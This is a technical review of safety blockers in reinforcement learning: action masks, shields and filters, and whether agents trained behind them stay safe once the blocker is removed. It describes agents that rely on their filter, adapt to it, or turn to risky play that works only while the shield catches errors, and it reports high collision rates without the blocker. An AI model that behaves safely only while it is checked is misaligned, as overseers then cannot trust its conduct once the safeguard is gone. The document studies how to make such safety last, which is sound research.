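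Now suppose a₂ is forbidden. The mask replaces its score with a huge negative number before the softmax, so a₂ gets a probability of almost zero and the other three get a third each. If the agent again chooses a₀ and receives a reward of 1, the gradient is [0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33]. The entry for a₂ is zero because the mask overwrites that score with a constant, so changing the score would not affect what the agent does. That entry is zero for any reward and any amount of training.

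Huang and Ontañón prove that this gradient, including the zero, is correct for the masked policy. The algorithm is improving an agent that will always have its mask.

The forbidden action's probability without the mask can still change, because it depends on the other scores too. Adding the masked gradient to the scores once gives 1.67, 0.67, 1 and 0.67. If the mask came off at this point, the forbidden action, a₂, would be the agent's second most likely choice at 23%, compared with 16% each for a₁ and a₃, although the agent has never tried it.

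Longer training usually helps, because the score of one allowed action rises well above the rest. Suppose a₀ reaches a score of 5 while a₁ and a₃ fall to −1. The forbidden action, whose score is still 1, then has a probability of 1.8%. An agent that always takes its top-scoring action would never choose it. But an agent that samples from its probabilities, as many do, would have an 84% chance of choosing it at least once in 100 such decisions.

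### Indirect influences on the score

So far, each score has been a separate number. In a real network, many states share the same weights, so experience in one state can change the score of an action in another. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, analyse this with the formula

z_a(s) = φ(s) · w_a,

where φ(s) is the list of features that the network computes from state s, and w_a is a list of weights belonging to action a. The mask prevents updates to w_a only in states where a is forbidden. If the agent takes a somewhere else and earns a reward, the update adds a multiple of that state's features to w_a. Suppose the two states have feature lists of length 1 with a dot product of 0.8. Whenever the score of a rises by 1 in the state where it is allowed, it also rises by 0.8 in the state where it is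 forbidden.

Zabounidis and colleagues observed something like this in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions. The "descend" action is essential for progress but works only on a staircase. Early in training, masked agents gave it a probability of about 0.3 to 0.5 in places where it was invalid, and only the mask stopped them from choosing it. A self-driving car that is allowed to accelerate on an open road but not towards a pedestrian could develop the same problem if its network represents the two situations similarly.

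Zabounidis and colleagues prove that if an unmasked agent finds an action inferior in every state it visits, the action also becomes less likely in similar states it hasn't visited. Its probability in those unvisited states is at most e^(−K)/n, where n is the number of actions and K is the total downward push on the action's score so far. In Craftax, the unmasked agents' probability of descending while on a staircase fell from 1/43 to below 1/10,000 within 50 million frames.

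The paper treats this spillover as a fault because the agent needs the stairs. For catastrophes, it would be welcome, because an aversion learned at a few ledges would extend to ledges the agent had never seen. But the agent has to try the action somewhere to acquire that aversion, and a mask that covers every ledge prevents it from trying.

Agents that estimate values have a related problem. A network produces a value for every action, but its values for actions the agent has never tried are extrapolations. Suppose the best allowed action is worth 6, and the estimates for twenty forbidden actions scatter around 3 with a standard deviation of 2. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, there is a 75% chance that at least one forbidden action has a higher estimate than the best allowed one. Normally the agent would try that action, get less reward than it estimated, and lower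 its estimate. If a mask blocks the action, the agent can't correct the error this way until the mask is removed.

This problem is well known in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes part of the risk of unsafe choices to a lack of data about some actions. The methods it studies fall back on an existing baseline policy where data are scarce. An agent whose blocker has been removed could similarly refuse any action it has rarely or never taken in similar states. That rule would be a sensible precaution, but it would in effect be a new blocker.

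### Removing the mask in a strategy game

Huang and Ontañón also tested agents after removing the mask. Their agents played μRTS, a simple real-time strategy game, and earned one point for harvesting a resource and another for bringing it back to base. At each step, the agent had to select a square containing a unit to command. Usually only two squares were valid, one with its worker and one with its base. A random selection would then be valid one time in eight on a 4×4 map and one time in 288 on a 24×24 map.

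The agents trained with a mask over the choice of unit and attack target, and were then evaluated without it. Episodes lasted at most 200 steps, and the results are averages over four training runs.

| Map | Return with mask | Return after removal | Invalid unit selections per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40 | 33.5 | 64 |
| 10×10 | 40 | 25.9 | 129 |
| 16×16 | 40 | 17.3 | 165 |
| 24×24 | 40 | 17.4 | 150 |

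Huang and Ontañón conclude that agents could still produce useful behaviour "to some extent" after losing their mask, and their results support this. If episodes on the largest map ran for the full 200 steps, about a quarter of the agent's selections were valid, roughly 70 times the rate expected by chance. Agents trained without a mask and penalised for invalid actions never averaged more than 1 point on the two largest maps. On the smallest map, though, the best penalised agent scored 40, compared with 33.5 for the agent that lost its mask.

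Some competence should survive, because rewards raised the scores of valid units while nothing directly changed the scores of empty squares. *Dynamic interval restrictions on action spaces in deep reinforcement learning* (Grams, 2023) also offers the explanation that the available actions for a given observation stay the same. An agent that strongly favours its worker on a familiar screen can keep doing so after the mask is removed.

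*Exploring the Use of Invalid Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Liang and colleagues, 2023) replicated the experiment with less encouraging results. It used the same game and set-up but trained for a million steps, twice as long. Once the mask was removed, the standard masked agent worked slightly on the 4×4 map and earned nothing on the others. The paper doesn't explain why its results differ from the earlier ones. Perhaps nothing in masked training controls the scores of forbidden actions, so those scores can depend on details such as the length of training.

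### Learning rules that do reach the forbidden action

Training with a mask can still change the forbidden action's score if the agent picks its actions with the mask on but calculates the gradient as if there were no mask. In the four-action example, it would choose among a₀, a₁ and a₃, then apply the original update of [0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25]. The score of a₂, the forbidden action, falls by 0.25 even though the agent never tried it.

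Huang and Ontañón called this "naive" masking and warned that it made the policy change too abruptly between updates. Hou and colleagues showed that its training objective has two parts, improving the masked policy and adjusting the total probability of forbidden actions. When they removed the mask, agents trained this way still earned roughly 30 points. A third method, which corrects for the difference between the masked policy that acts and the unmasked policy being trained, scored even higher without the mask.

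The naive update can push in the wrong direction. Most modern algorithms replace the raw reward with the difference between the actual and expected results. If a₀ turns out worse than expected by 1, every sign flips and the forbidden action's score rises by 0.25. Whether the agent ends up avoiding the action therefore depends on how often its results are better than expected, not on any information about the action itself.

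Imitation steers an agent away from blocked actions more consistently. MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari games without being given the rules, searches through possible moves and trains its network to imitate the search's choice of moves. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) reports that MuZero masks illegal moves only at the first step of each search. It needs no mask deeper in the search, because the network quickly learns not to predict moves that never occur in its training games.

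When a network learns to match target probabilities, the push on each action's score is the target minus the current probability. If the same four actions each start at 0.25 and the search recommends 0.6, 0.2, 0 and 0.2, the push is [0.35, −0.05, −0.25, −0.05]. A forbidden action always has a target of zero, so its score always falls. The network learns only that the move doesn't happen. That is enough for an illegal chess move, but an agent facing a new kind of ledge would need to have learned why nobody steps off.

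### Removing the mask in Craftax and MiniHack

Zabounidis and colleagues ran a larger test in 2026. They trained agents on Craftax, on a simpler version called Craftax-Classic, and on a MiniHack task in which the agent must navigate rooms with closed doors. In Craftax, their strongest type of masked agent averaged 45.6 points with the true mask and −0.9 without it. Two other network designs also fell to −0.9, from 38.3 and 30.4. In MiniHack, masked agents' scores fell from between 0.9 and 1.0 to between 0.1 and 0.3.

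It is not entirely clear what these agents used in place of the true mask. The results table lists their scores under "predicted" masks, which come from an extra part of the network that judges which actions are valid, but the masked-only agents had no such part. Zabounidis and colleagues write that the true masks were unavailable, and in an appendix they attribute the collapse to the missing predictor. They never state whether the agents chose freely among all 43 actions or had a mask from an untrained predictor.

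It seems more likely that the agents chose freely once the mask was removed than that an untrained predictor blocked their actions at random. The agents trained without a mask had no predictor either, and they scored the same in both test conditions, as expected if agents without a predictor acted unmasked. If an untrained predictor did block actions at random, the collapse would not be evidence of what masked training teaches.

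The size of the collapse is odd in either case. Each lost health point reduces the reward by 0.1, so an agent that achieves nothing and loses nine points scores −0.9. Between five and eight of the 43 actions are typically valid at a time, so even an agent choosing at random would pick a valid one every five to nine steps on average, and would probably reach an easy achievement occasionally. A masked agent acting without the mask must have done worse than random, perhaps because its probabilities were concentrated on useless actions, such as descending where there were no stairs.

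To find the cause, the researchers compared the network's internal features in states where an action was valid with those in states where it was invalid. In masked agents, the two sets had a correlation of about 0.8 or higher (1 would mean they rise and fall together perfectly). Training did little to separate them because the mask already blocked the invalid actions.

### Teaching the network to predict validity

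To fix this, Zabounidis and colleagues kept the mask during training but added a second task. An extra output (a "head") on the same network predicted whether each action was valid, and the simulator supplied the correct answers. This reduced the correlation to about 0.4. When they used the predictions as a mask, the agent scored 43.2 in Craftax, below the 48.8 it scored with the true mask but close to the 43.9 of an agent that trained and played without any mask.

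The predictor's training method affected the result. A standard method that concentrates on hard examples gave only 21.2. A method that put more weight on mistakes that would change what the agent does worked better. For example, if the agent is very likely to descend, a wrong judgement about descending counts for more than one about a potion it would never drink.

For catastrophes, that weighting would also need to account for how much harm a mistake does. The predictor was right about 99% of the time. If that figure applies to each action separately, the predictor would make an average of 0.43 errors per step across its 43 judgements. Most of these errors would be harmless in Craftax, but a designer would want a separate figure for the few fatal actions.

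The result also falls short of a successful removal, because the agent's own network produced a new mask to replace the old one. The main results cover only true and predicted masks for this agent, so they don't show how its policy would perform with no mask. The lower correlation doesn't show this either. For descending, the correlation fell to about 0.3 in agents trained without a mask, which Zabounidis and colleagues attribute to those agents having nearly stopped choosing that action.

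*Diagnosing Constraint Awareness for Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning in MEC* (Sayegh, Al Housseini et al., 2026) found a weaker version of the same pattern. The agents assigned computing tasks from moving vehicles to roadside servers. One agent trained with a mask that prevented it from choosing servers that couldn't take the task, and an otherwise identical agent was penalised for choosing them. The researchers estimated how much each input contributed to the agents' decisions. Inputs that determine whether a server is available, such as its free memory, accounted for 52% of the total contribution in the masked agent and 60% in the penalised one.

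The masked agent did slightly better than the penalised agent under conditions like those in training. With seven or more servers, beyond the range it had trained on, its share of accepted tasks fell sharply, while the penalised agent's fell more gradually. This supports the idea that masked agents are less sensitive to what makes an action invalid. It is only indirect evidence about removing the mask, because the experiment changed the environment instead.

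### From useless actions to catastrophic ones

Most of the forbidden actions in these experiments are pointless rather than dangerous. Selecting an empty square in μRTS wastes a turn, and trying to descend without a staircase in Craftax does nothing. The Craftax masks also forbid one dangerous action, walking into lava, which ends the episode in Craftax-Classic. But the reported scores don't separate lava deaths from other failures.

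In one way, the results look worse than they would for a catastrophe blocker, because the games forbid most actions at every step, which gives an agent without its mask many ways to go wrong. A catastrophe blocker might forbid one action in forty, and only in a few places. Mistakes in the games can also repeat. If an agent selects an empty square, the next screen looks almost the same and the agent may well select that square again, so 165 invalid selections could come from a handful of confusing situations.

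In another way, the results look too optimistic about catastrophes. An agent that wastes 64 turns and still earns 33.5 out of 40 points harvests reasonably well, but its behaviour would not be useful if each of those turns had been a catastrophe. The agent also gains nothing from useless actions, whereas a catastrophic shortcut may earn more reward than the safe route.

The scores therefore don't carry over to catastrophes, but two other results do. The gradient is still zero, because its calculation doesn't use the reason an action is forbidden. A masked network can also still strongly favour a forbidden action without anyone noticing, since this depends on shared weights and not on what the action would do. Better evidence on actual harm comes from grid worlds in which researchers removed a shield and counted the violations.

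### No practice near the edge

Even an agent that has learned which actions to avoid may not know how to get back to safety, because it never practises this if a blocker always keeps it well away from danger.

In Pranger and Könighofer's lava environment, the agent can slip, so their mask keeps it a minimum distance from the lava, which depends on how much risk the designers accept. The agent may learn to cross the room perfectly, but it never trains on the squares beside the lava. Without the mask, a slip or a poor choice could put it there for the first time.

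Even rare visits to such places can make a catastrophe likely. Suppose the agent has a 1% chance of ending up in the unfamiliar strip at each step. Over 1,000 steps, it can expect about ten visits. If it has a 90% chance of handling each visit correctly, its chance of surviving ten visits is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

Letting an agent get close to danger doesn't guarantee that it learns to get back to safety. Pranger and Könighofer's unshielded agent could approach the lava freely and eventually earned a reasonable reward, but it kept committing violations throughout training. In a second environment, the shield assumes that an adversary will behave as badly as possible. Pranger and Könighofer write that this shield lets the agent concentrate on its task instead of "discovering avoidance strategies through trial and error", which is a benefit as long as the shield stays on.

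*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that most shields that correct an agent's choice intervene only when it is about to take an unsafe action, and then substitute a safe fallback. An agent behind such a shield gets close to danger, but the fallback performs the recovery, so the agent's own policy may never have to brake or turn away. The agent could still learn some of this skill from the fallback if it learns from executed actions.

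One could also train the missing skill separately. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes recovery policies, which learn to take over when the main policy is likely to enter an unsafe state and to steer away from risky regions. The textbook recommends them when recognising the boundary of safety is easier than learning the best behaviour overall. Recovery policies still need experience of risky regions. For a true catastrophe, that experience has to come from a simulator or from near misses that the blocker can reliably stop.

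### Inferring danger from a model

An agent that can predict the consequences of its actions may be able to recognise a danger it has never experienced. Suppose a delivery robot has learned on open ground that it brakes at 2 metres per second squared. At 2 metres per second, it needs 2²/(2 × 2) = 1 metre to stop. If it knows a ledge is half a metre ahead, it can work out that braking now would be too late, even if a blocker has always stopped it much earlier.

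To avoid a fall by predicting it, the robot needs predictions that hold in a situation the blocker kept out of its training data. It must also recognise the predicted outcome as bad. If its data contain no falls, it might predict one correctly and still assign it no penalty. Designers could supply that judgement through recordings of other robots' accidents or a rule about falls.

Schrittwieser and colleagues train MuZero to predict rewards, values and its own choice of moves, without requiring its internal states to match the real state of the game. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), Guei, Ju and colleagues trained versions with an extra network that turned these internal states back into pictures. The pictures were less accurate the further ahead MuZero looked, and also for positions from early in training, which the final model no longer encountered. Some showed blurry stones that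 weren't on the board, or left out the ball in Pong.

MuZero still played well because its planning compensated for many of the errors. One bad prediction among many seldom decides a board game, but a robot's choice of whether to drive towards a ledge might depend on a single prediction about a place it has never been.

A replacement blocker can give the model false data about a blocked action, which is worse than leaving a gap. If the training records pair each result with the action the agent proposed, as with the silent blocker at the fork, the model will predict that driving off the ledge leaves the robot safely on the ground. If they pair it with the action that was executed, the model has no data about driving off.

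Designers can also build the predictions into the blocker. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) describes DreamAvoid, a system that generates several candidate movements, predicts the short-term consequences of each, and intervenes only during critical phases of a task. This may let a robot operate without a hand-written safety rule, but DreamAvoid is still checking its actions.

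A blocker that relies on a learned model needs data about forbidden actions, just as the agent does. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates its shield as the agent gathers experience. This requires data on actions the shield currently blocks, which the paper describes as a trade-off between safety and exploration. If even one catastrophe is unacceptable, that exploration can't take place in the real environment, and the model's accuracy is limited by the simulator or accident records it learns from.

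## Does penalising blocked attempts make the avoidance last?

An agent penalised for each veto can learn something about a forbidden action without carrying it out. In studies that later switched the blocker off, penalised agents usually did better than agents whose mistakes the blocker had corrected without a penalty. But most penalised agents were less safe than they had been with the blocker on, and some did worse than agents trained without a blocker.

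### Three ways to charge for a veto

The simplest charge is a flat penalty. If the agent proposes a, and the blocker sends a replacement action a* to the environment, the agent receives

r(s, a*) − β,

where β is the same for every veto. (HIRL gave the penalty alone and dropped the rest of the reward.)

In theory, any β above zero is enough to ensure that the policy with the highest return never triggers a veto. An agent that proposes the forbidden action gets the return from a* minus β, and it could avoid the deduction by proposing a* itself. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) makes this argument for safety filters, but adds that training may not find such a policy and that the size of the penalty matters in practice. At the fork, a penalty of 0.01 would make the shortcut worth 5.99 against the road's 6, and an agent whose estimates are off by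 0.1 couldn't reliably tell which is better.

A flat penalty applies only to actions the agent proposes. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* introduced the informed shield, which penalises every forbidden action in the current state, whether or not the agent proposed it. In its simplest form, the update for each blocked action b is

Q(s, b) ← Q(s, b) + α(−100 − Q(s, b)).

The agent can then learn something about every blocked exit in one visit to a crossing, but the penalty is the same for all of them. If the shield blocks anything with more than a 1% risk of a crash, an exit with a 2% risk and one that leads straight into a wall both get −100.

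The informed penalty also doesn't discourage the agent from entering states with few safe actions. Q-learning values a state by its best action, so a crossing with one safe exit worth 20 and two exits at −100 gets the same value as a crossing with three safe exits worth 20. The two are equally good only if the agent never takes a −100 exit.

For continuous commands, the penalty can grow with the size of the filter's correction:

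r − w‖u_proposed − u_executed‖², where w is a weight.

When the robot is half a metre from an obstacle, it may approach at no more than 0.5 metres per second. If it proposes 2 metres per second, the correction is 1.5 and the penalty is 2.25w. If it proposes 0.6, the correction is 0.1 and the penalty is only 0.01w.

Penalising the difference between the proposed and corrected actions shows the agent which way to improve. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls the problem this addresses "action aliasing". If a silent filter turns proposed actions of 0.6 and 2 into 0.5, the agent gets the same result either way and has no reason to prefer 0.6. A flat penalty doesn't help, because it is the same for both. Aliasing can stop learning altogether. In *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 4 of 10 agents learning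 to balance a pole on a cart stalled from the start without a correction penalty. None stalled when trained with the penalty and a critic that learned from the proposed actions.

However, an action that needs only a small correction can still be dangerous. Suppose the robot always approaches 0.1 metres per second faster than the filter would allow. The penalty is only 0.01w per step, but without the filter the robot hits the obstacle after 1.8 seconds. The squared penalty is weakest for small excesses like this, so training may not remove them. A filter that keeps an extra safety margin of more than 10 centimetres would make this particular error harmless.

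Yang and colleagues use a formula that charges more for slight excesses:

r_cbf = min(m, 0) + exp(−‖u_proposed − u_executed‖²/σ²) − 1

m is the margin by which the proposal satisfies the safety condition, so it is negative when the filter intervenes. With their σ of 0.5, the penalty is 0.14 for an excess of 0.1 and 2.5 for an excess of 1.5, before they multiply both by 100.

### The Snake experiment

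*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* tested informed shields in a two-player version of the game Snake. Each snake collects apples of its own colour in a network of corridors. A snake wins by eating all its apples first or by cutting off its rival, and the game is a tie if their heads collide. The learning snake picks a corridor at each crossing. The shield uses a model of how the rival moves to calculate the probability of a collision in the near future, and it blocks every corridor whose risk exceeds a threshold.

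The researchers trained deep Q-learning agents for 270,000 steps against a pre-trained opponent. An agent earned 10 points for an apple and 100 for a win, and lost 100 for a defeat and 50 for a tie. These rewards encouraged risky play, since a snake has to get close to its rival to cut it off. One agent trained without a shield and one with a silent shield at a threshold of 0.01. Two others trained with informed shields, at thresholds of 0.01 and 0.5, which deducted 100 points for each blocked action. Each agent then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the 0.01 shield.

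| Training | Wins without shield | Average reward without shield | Wins with shield | Average reward with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 78.1 | 913 | 96.0 |
| Silent shield, 0.01 | 698 | 39.1 | 906 | 93.3 |
| Informed shield, 0.01 | 776 | 60.3 | 919 | 97.5 |
| Informed shield, 0.5 | 741 | 45.1 | 925 | 96.9 |

With the shield on, all four agents look about equally good. Without it, the silently shielded agent won 172 fewer games than the agent trained without a shield. The agent trained with the strict informed shield won 78 more games than the silently shielded one, closing a little under half of that gap, and the agent trained with the permissive informed shield won 43 more.

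Winning also depends on skill at collecting apples, so the researchers measured collisions separately. They repeatedly paused training, ran the agents without a shield and counted the collisions. The agent that never had a shield learned to avoid collisions best.

The gap of 78 wins is too large to be due to chance in the test games, but the paper reports no repeated training runs, so some of it could be due to chance in training. A second experiment makes that less likely. It used a different map and a more cautious agent, which earned 30 points per apple and nothing for cutting off its rival. Agents trained without a shield again had the fewest collisions once the shields were off. Agents trained with the strict informed shield did clearly better than those trained with the silent one, while those trained with the permissive informed shield failed to learn the safety rules, much like those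 trained with the silent one.

### Why the penalty fell short

The paper suggests that the penalty might come too early. The shield penalises a choice that could lead to a collision some moves later, whereas an unprotected snake also gets penalised for the move that kills it. The researchers think the gap between the action and the harm may make the safety rule harder to learn.

An early penalty can help the agent learn, because reinforcement learning usually has trouble tracing a late penalty back to the choice that caused it. If a crash carries a penalty of −100 and the discount factor is 0.9, a crash five moves later adds only −59 to the value of the original choice, and the agent may need many games to learn even that. An informed shield applies the full −100 immediately.

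The explanation is more plausible if the danger is hard for the agent to recognise. Just before a crash, the snake's head is next to a body, but whether a corridor has a 2% risk depends on where both snakes are and where the rival is likely to turn. The shield calculates this risk, while the agent's network has to estimate it from the picture.

The shield with the 0.5 threshold blocks an action only when a collision is likely, yet agents learned less from it in both experiments. If early blocking were the main problem, they should have learned more. But this shield also penalises fewer actions, which could explain the result.

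Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, found some evidence in favour of late intervention. They trained 880 agents on balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft. Some had blockers that waited until the last moment and then handed control to a backup controller. Others had filters that made small corrections as the agent neared the limit. A last-moment blocker was the most effective design for training agents to do well without one. However, Hamilton and colleagues attribute this to the wider range of situations these agents explored, not to the timing of the penalty.

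Their account fits the rival explanation that shielded agents never see the states that follow a mistake. A snake behind a strict shield gets little practice at escaping, like the agent kept away from the lava.

Gadipudi and colleagues tested this idea most directly, although they worked with robots and their comparison included no penalty for corrections. When they also trained their soft actor-critic agents to copy the filter's answers in artificial near-collision states, the share of episodes with a collision when run without the filter fell from 98.3% to zero.

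But missing states can't explain most of that 98.3%. Robots trained with a different algorithm, which learned only from executed actions, collided in 8.0% of episodes with no extra states. Most of the collisions in the original scene therefore seem to have come from crediting unsafe proposals with safe outcomes. The missing states mattered more with sixteen robots instead of three. Robots trained with either algorithm collided in every episode without the extra training, and in 13% and 7% of episodes with it.

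An informed shield already fixes the crediting problem, because a blocked action gets −100 instead of the safe action's result. Missing states are therefore a good candidate explanation for the remaining gap in Snake. However, the poor result at the 0.5 threshold counts against this explanation, because that shield let the snake into riskier positions.

The shield may also have made risky play worthwhile. The researchers noticed that all three shielded versions of the risk-taking agent concentrated on cutting off the rival instead of eating apples. This is a good strategy when a shield prevents the fatal move, but without one it takes precision that the agent never needed in training. Risky play can't be the whole explanation, because the cautious agent gained nothing from cutting off its rival and still learned less behind a shield.

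A simple experiment could help separate these explanations. Researchers could freeze a trained snake, remove its shield, and start it in two sets of positions. One set would contain crossings common in shielded training, where the shield vetoed a corridor. The other would contain positions one move after a mistake, where escape is still possible. If the agent can't recognise early danger, it should choose badly at the familiar crossings. If it only lacks experience of what follows a mistake, it should choose well at those crossings but fail in the unfamiliar positions.

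### Penalised corrections on a quadrotor

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues varied the size of the penalty. Their agents learned to fly a simulated quadrotor, a small drone with four rotors, around a figure-eight in five seconds. A filter corrected unsafe commands during training and ensured that every flight began from a safe state. The agents' reward included the squared correction penalty described above, with a weight between 0.1 and 100. The researchers trained five agents at each weight and tested each from 100 starting points. A perfect flight would score 250.

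| Weight on the correction penalty | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

At a penalty weight of 0.1, the agents flew well with the filter but very poorly without it. Their average score without it was 11.2, which is what a drone would score if it stayed about 1.2 metres off course throughout. At a weight of 10, removing the filter did not lower the average score, although scores varied more than three times as much as with the filter on.

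A team could easily choose the wrong weight if it tested its agents only with the filter on. It would pick a weight of 1, which has the highest return in that condition. Raising the weight to 10 lowers that return by 3.4 points but increases the return without the filter by 179.5.

A drone can earn a high return while flying unsafely. The permitted area was 5% smaller than the figure-eight, so a drone that followed the path exactly would leave it. Some agents trained and tested without a filter scored as much as 229, more than any filter-trained agent. In testing, no agent violated the constraints with the filter on, but agents trained at every penalty weight violated them without it, though less often at higher weights. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues conclude that the filter should stay on even when training penalises corrections.

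### Other tests with the blocker on and off

Hamilton and colleagues used a flat penalty and tested every agent with and without its blocker. The results varied by task. In one set of experiments, all the pendulum agents succeeded in both conditions, whether or not they had been penalised. In two-dimensional docking, agents blocked without a penalty succeeded 92% of the time with the blocker and 34% without it, compared with 73% and 46% for penalised agents. In three-dimensional docking, penalised agents did as well without the blocker (92%) as with it (89%), while agents blocked without a penalty succeeded 50% of the time with the blocker and 44% without it.

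Whether an agent came to depend on its blocker also varied with the random seed, so a single training run would have been unreliable evidence. The docking penalty was only 0.001 for each step on which the blocker intervened. Episodes lasted at most 1,000 steps, so even an agent that needed constant correction lost no more than 1 point per episode, the same as the reward for docking. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of larger penalties to future work.

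Yang and colleagues got a better result with their combined formula. Penalising the agent for corrections raised the share of rooms in which it succeeded without the filter from 38.7% to 92.7%. That is most of the way to the 99.0% that the penalised agent achieved with the filter on.

The filter itself contributed little to that 92.7%. An agent trained with the same safety penalty but no filter reached 91.9%, and a difference of 8 rooms in 1,000 could easily be chance. When the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's movements, the gap widened to 91.7% against 87.6%. An agent trained with neither filter nor safety penalty succeeded in 51.4% of rooms, better than the silently filtered agent did once its filter was removed. The filter's main benefit was preventing collisions during training, which is essential if the collisions are real rather than simulated.

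Gadipudi and colleagues later tried this method on teams of robots and had much less success. In their hardest setting, with three robots, four obstacles and only local sensing, adding the penalty cut the share of unfiltered episodes with a collision from 98.3% to 44.0%, but it also cut the share of robots that reached their goals from 100% to 11.4%. The penalty discouraged the robots from approaching anything, and every route through a crowded crossing passes close to something. Some of the drop in collisions may therefore have come from robots that never got far. These tests used a different learning algorithm from Yang and colleagues', so they don't show that the original version would fail equally badly.

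In both the Snake and docking experiments, training without a blocker while penalising real violations was among the best ways to produce an agent that is safe on its own. This is useful in simulators, but it doesn't help if the agent has to train where a violation would be a catastrophe.

### Falling intervention counts

A blocker often intervenes less as training goes on. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to plan the path of a simulated drifting car. At each step, the agent proposed how sharply the path should curve, and a filter adjusted the proposal to keep the car within 1.5 metres of the track's reference line. The filter made heavy corrections early in training and few later. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent had learned to act safely by itself, and suggest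 that time-critical applications could leave out the filter after enough training.

The paper doesn't report a test of whether the avoidance lasts once the filter is removed. Its comparisons include agents that trained and drove without a filter, but not the filter-trained agent driving alone. The reward also didn't penalise corrections, so the agent had no direct incentive to make the filter unnecessary.

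The number of corrections may have fallen because the agent learned to drive safely. But Zhou and colleagues also gradually reduced the random noise added to its actions during training, and less noise leads to fewer corrections even if the underlying policy hasn't changed. If the decay rate they give applies at every step, and all 3,000 episodes ran to full length, the noise fell to about 7% of its initial level.

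An agent can also adapt to its filter. The robots in *Turning Safety into Competence* learn to "cooperate with the filter" and choose strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides. This makes sense for those robots because the same filter stays on at deployment. But some of those strategies may work only because the filter catches occasional errors.

Those occasional errors can affect most episodes. Suppose a filter corrects one action in 1,000 and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. If the corrections are independent, 63% of episodes contain at least one. Without the filter, the agent leaves its usual path in all of those episodes, and each error can lead to more errors in places the agent has never been.

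Data from Gadipudi and colleagues show that ordinary driving can be a misleading guide to a policy's safety. They measured how far each policy's actions broke the filter's rules, both on its own unfiltered routes and in a set of test states that included many near-collisions. One agent, trained with a filter and a penalty, typically broke the rules by only 0.04 metres per second on its own routes, yet it collided in 22% of episodes. In the test states, its typical violation was 0.81 metres per second, about twenty times as large. Across 21 policies, those with larger violations in the test states also tended to collide more often, with a rank correlation of 0.88. Counting vetoes in deliberately dangerous situations is therefore likely to reveal more than watching the count fall during training.

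If the filter makes no corrections, that is much stronger evidence that the agent will behave the same way without it than if the filter makes a few. Gadipudi and colleagues prove, for a simple model of robot motion, that if the filter would never correct a policy along a given path, the robot follows the same path without the filter. To use this result, researchers would have to freeze the policy, turn off exploration, and test it from the starting points it will face in use. Even then, if the filter makes no corrections in 1,000 independent episodes, the true rate of episodes with corrections could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the 95% confidence level.

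## Can a policy trained under a blocker be made safe on its own?

If a policy never triggers its blocker, removing the blocker changes nothing, as long as the policy faces the same situations as before. Several training methods are designed to produce such a policy. One has a proven upper bound on the risk without the blocker, but the bound is very loose at realistic settings. In tests without a blocker, these methods usually produced safer policies than competing methods did, but few of those policies avoided violations entirely.

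### Ending the episode at every veto

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) starts from a backup policy, such as braking to a halt. The backup needn't earn any reward, but it must reliably avoid catastrophe when started from the states where episodes begin. The paper's method, SAILR, also needs an estimate Q̄(s,a) of the risk of catastrophe if the agent takes action a in state s and the backup takes over from the next step. This estimate discounts later catastrophes in the same way that later rewards are discounted.

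The blocker compares this risk with the risk of letting the backup act immediately. If μ is the backup policy, the difference is

Ā(s,a) = Q̄(s,a) − Q̄(s,μ),

and the blocker vetoes the action when Ā is above a threshold η. Suppose a car has a 1% chance of crashing if it brakes now, and a 6% chance if it accelerates for one step and then brakes. The difference is 0.05, so a blocker with η = 0.02 vetoes the acceleration. On sheet ice, the two figures might be 90% and 90.5%. The blocker then allows the acceleration, because the backup would hardly do better. A blocker that vetoed everything with a risk above 5% would stop every action on the ice, including any that might save the car.

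After a veto, the backup steers the real robot to safety, but the training data leave this out and show the episode ending at the veto with a reward of −1. This is much harsher than a flat penalty that lets the episode continue. If the agent can earn up to 1 point per step and the discount factor is 0.99, its future may be worth as much as 100 points, and a veto replaces that with −1. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train on this modified problem.

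### Why the policy stays safe without the blocker

Wagener and colleagues prove that the trained policy's risk of catastrophe without the blocker is at most

Q̄(start, μ) + (σ + η)/(1 − γ) + ε.

The first term is the backup's estimated risk from the start of an episode. ε is how far the policy's return falls short of the best possible return in the substitute problem. σ measures how inconsistent the risk estimates are. It is the largest amount by which Q̄'s estimate for an action falls below the discounted risk Q̄ gives for the next state, and it is zero if Q̄ is exact.

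The theorem assumes that a catastrophe is permanent, that the agent earns nothing after it, and that all other rewards lie between 0 and 1. It also requires that wherever the blocker vetoes one action, it allows another. SAILR's rule ensures this if the backup only uses actions that the agent could also choose.

The proof first shows that the best policy for the substitute problem never triggers a veto. If it did, it could do better by replacing the vetoed action with an allowed one, which would avoid the −1 and let it keep collecting rewards. A policy whose return is within ε of the best triggers a veto with probability at most ε, because each veto lowers the return by at least 1.

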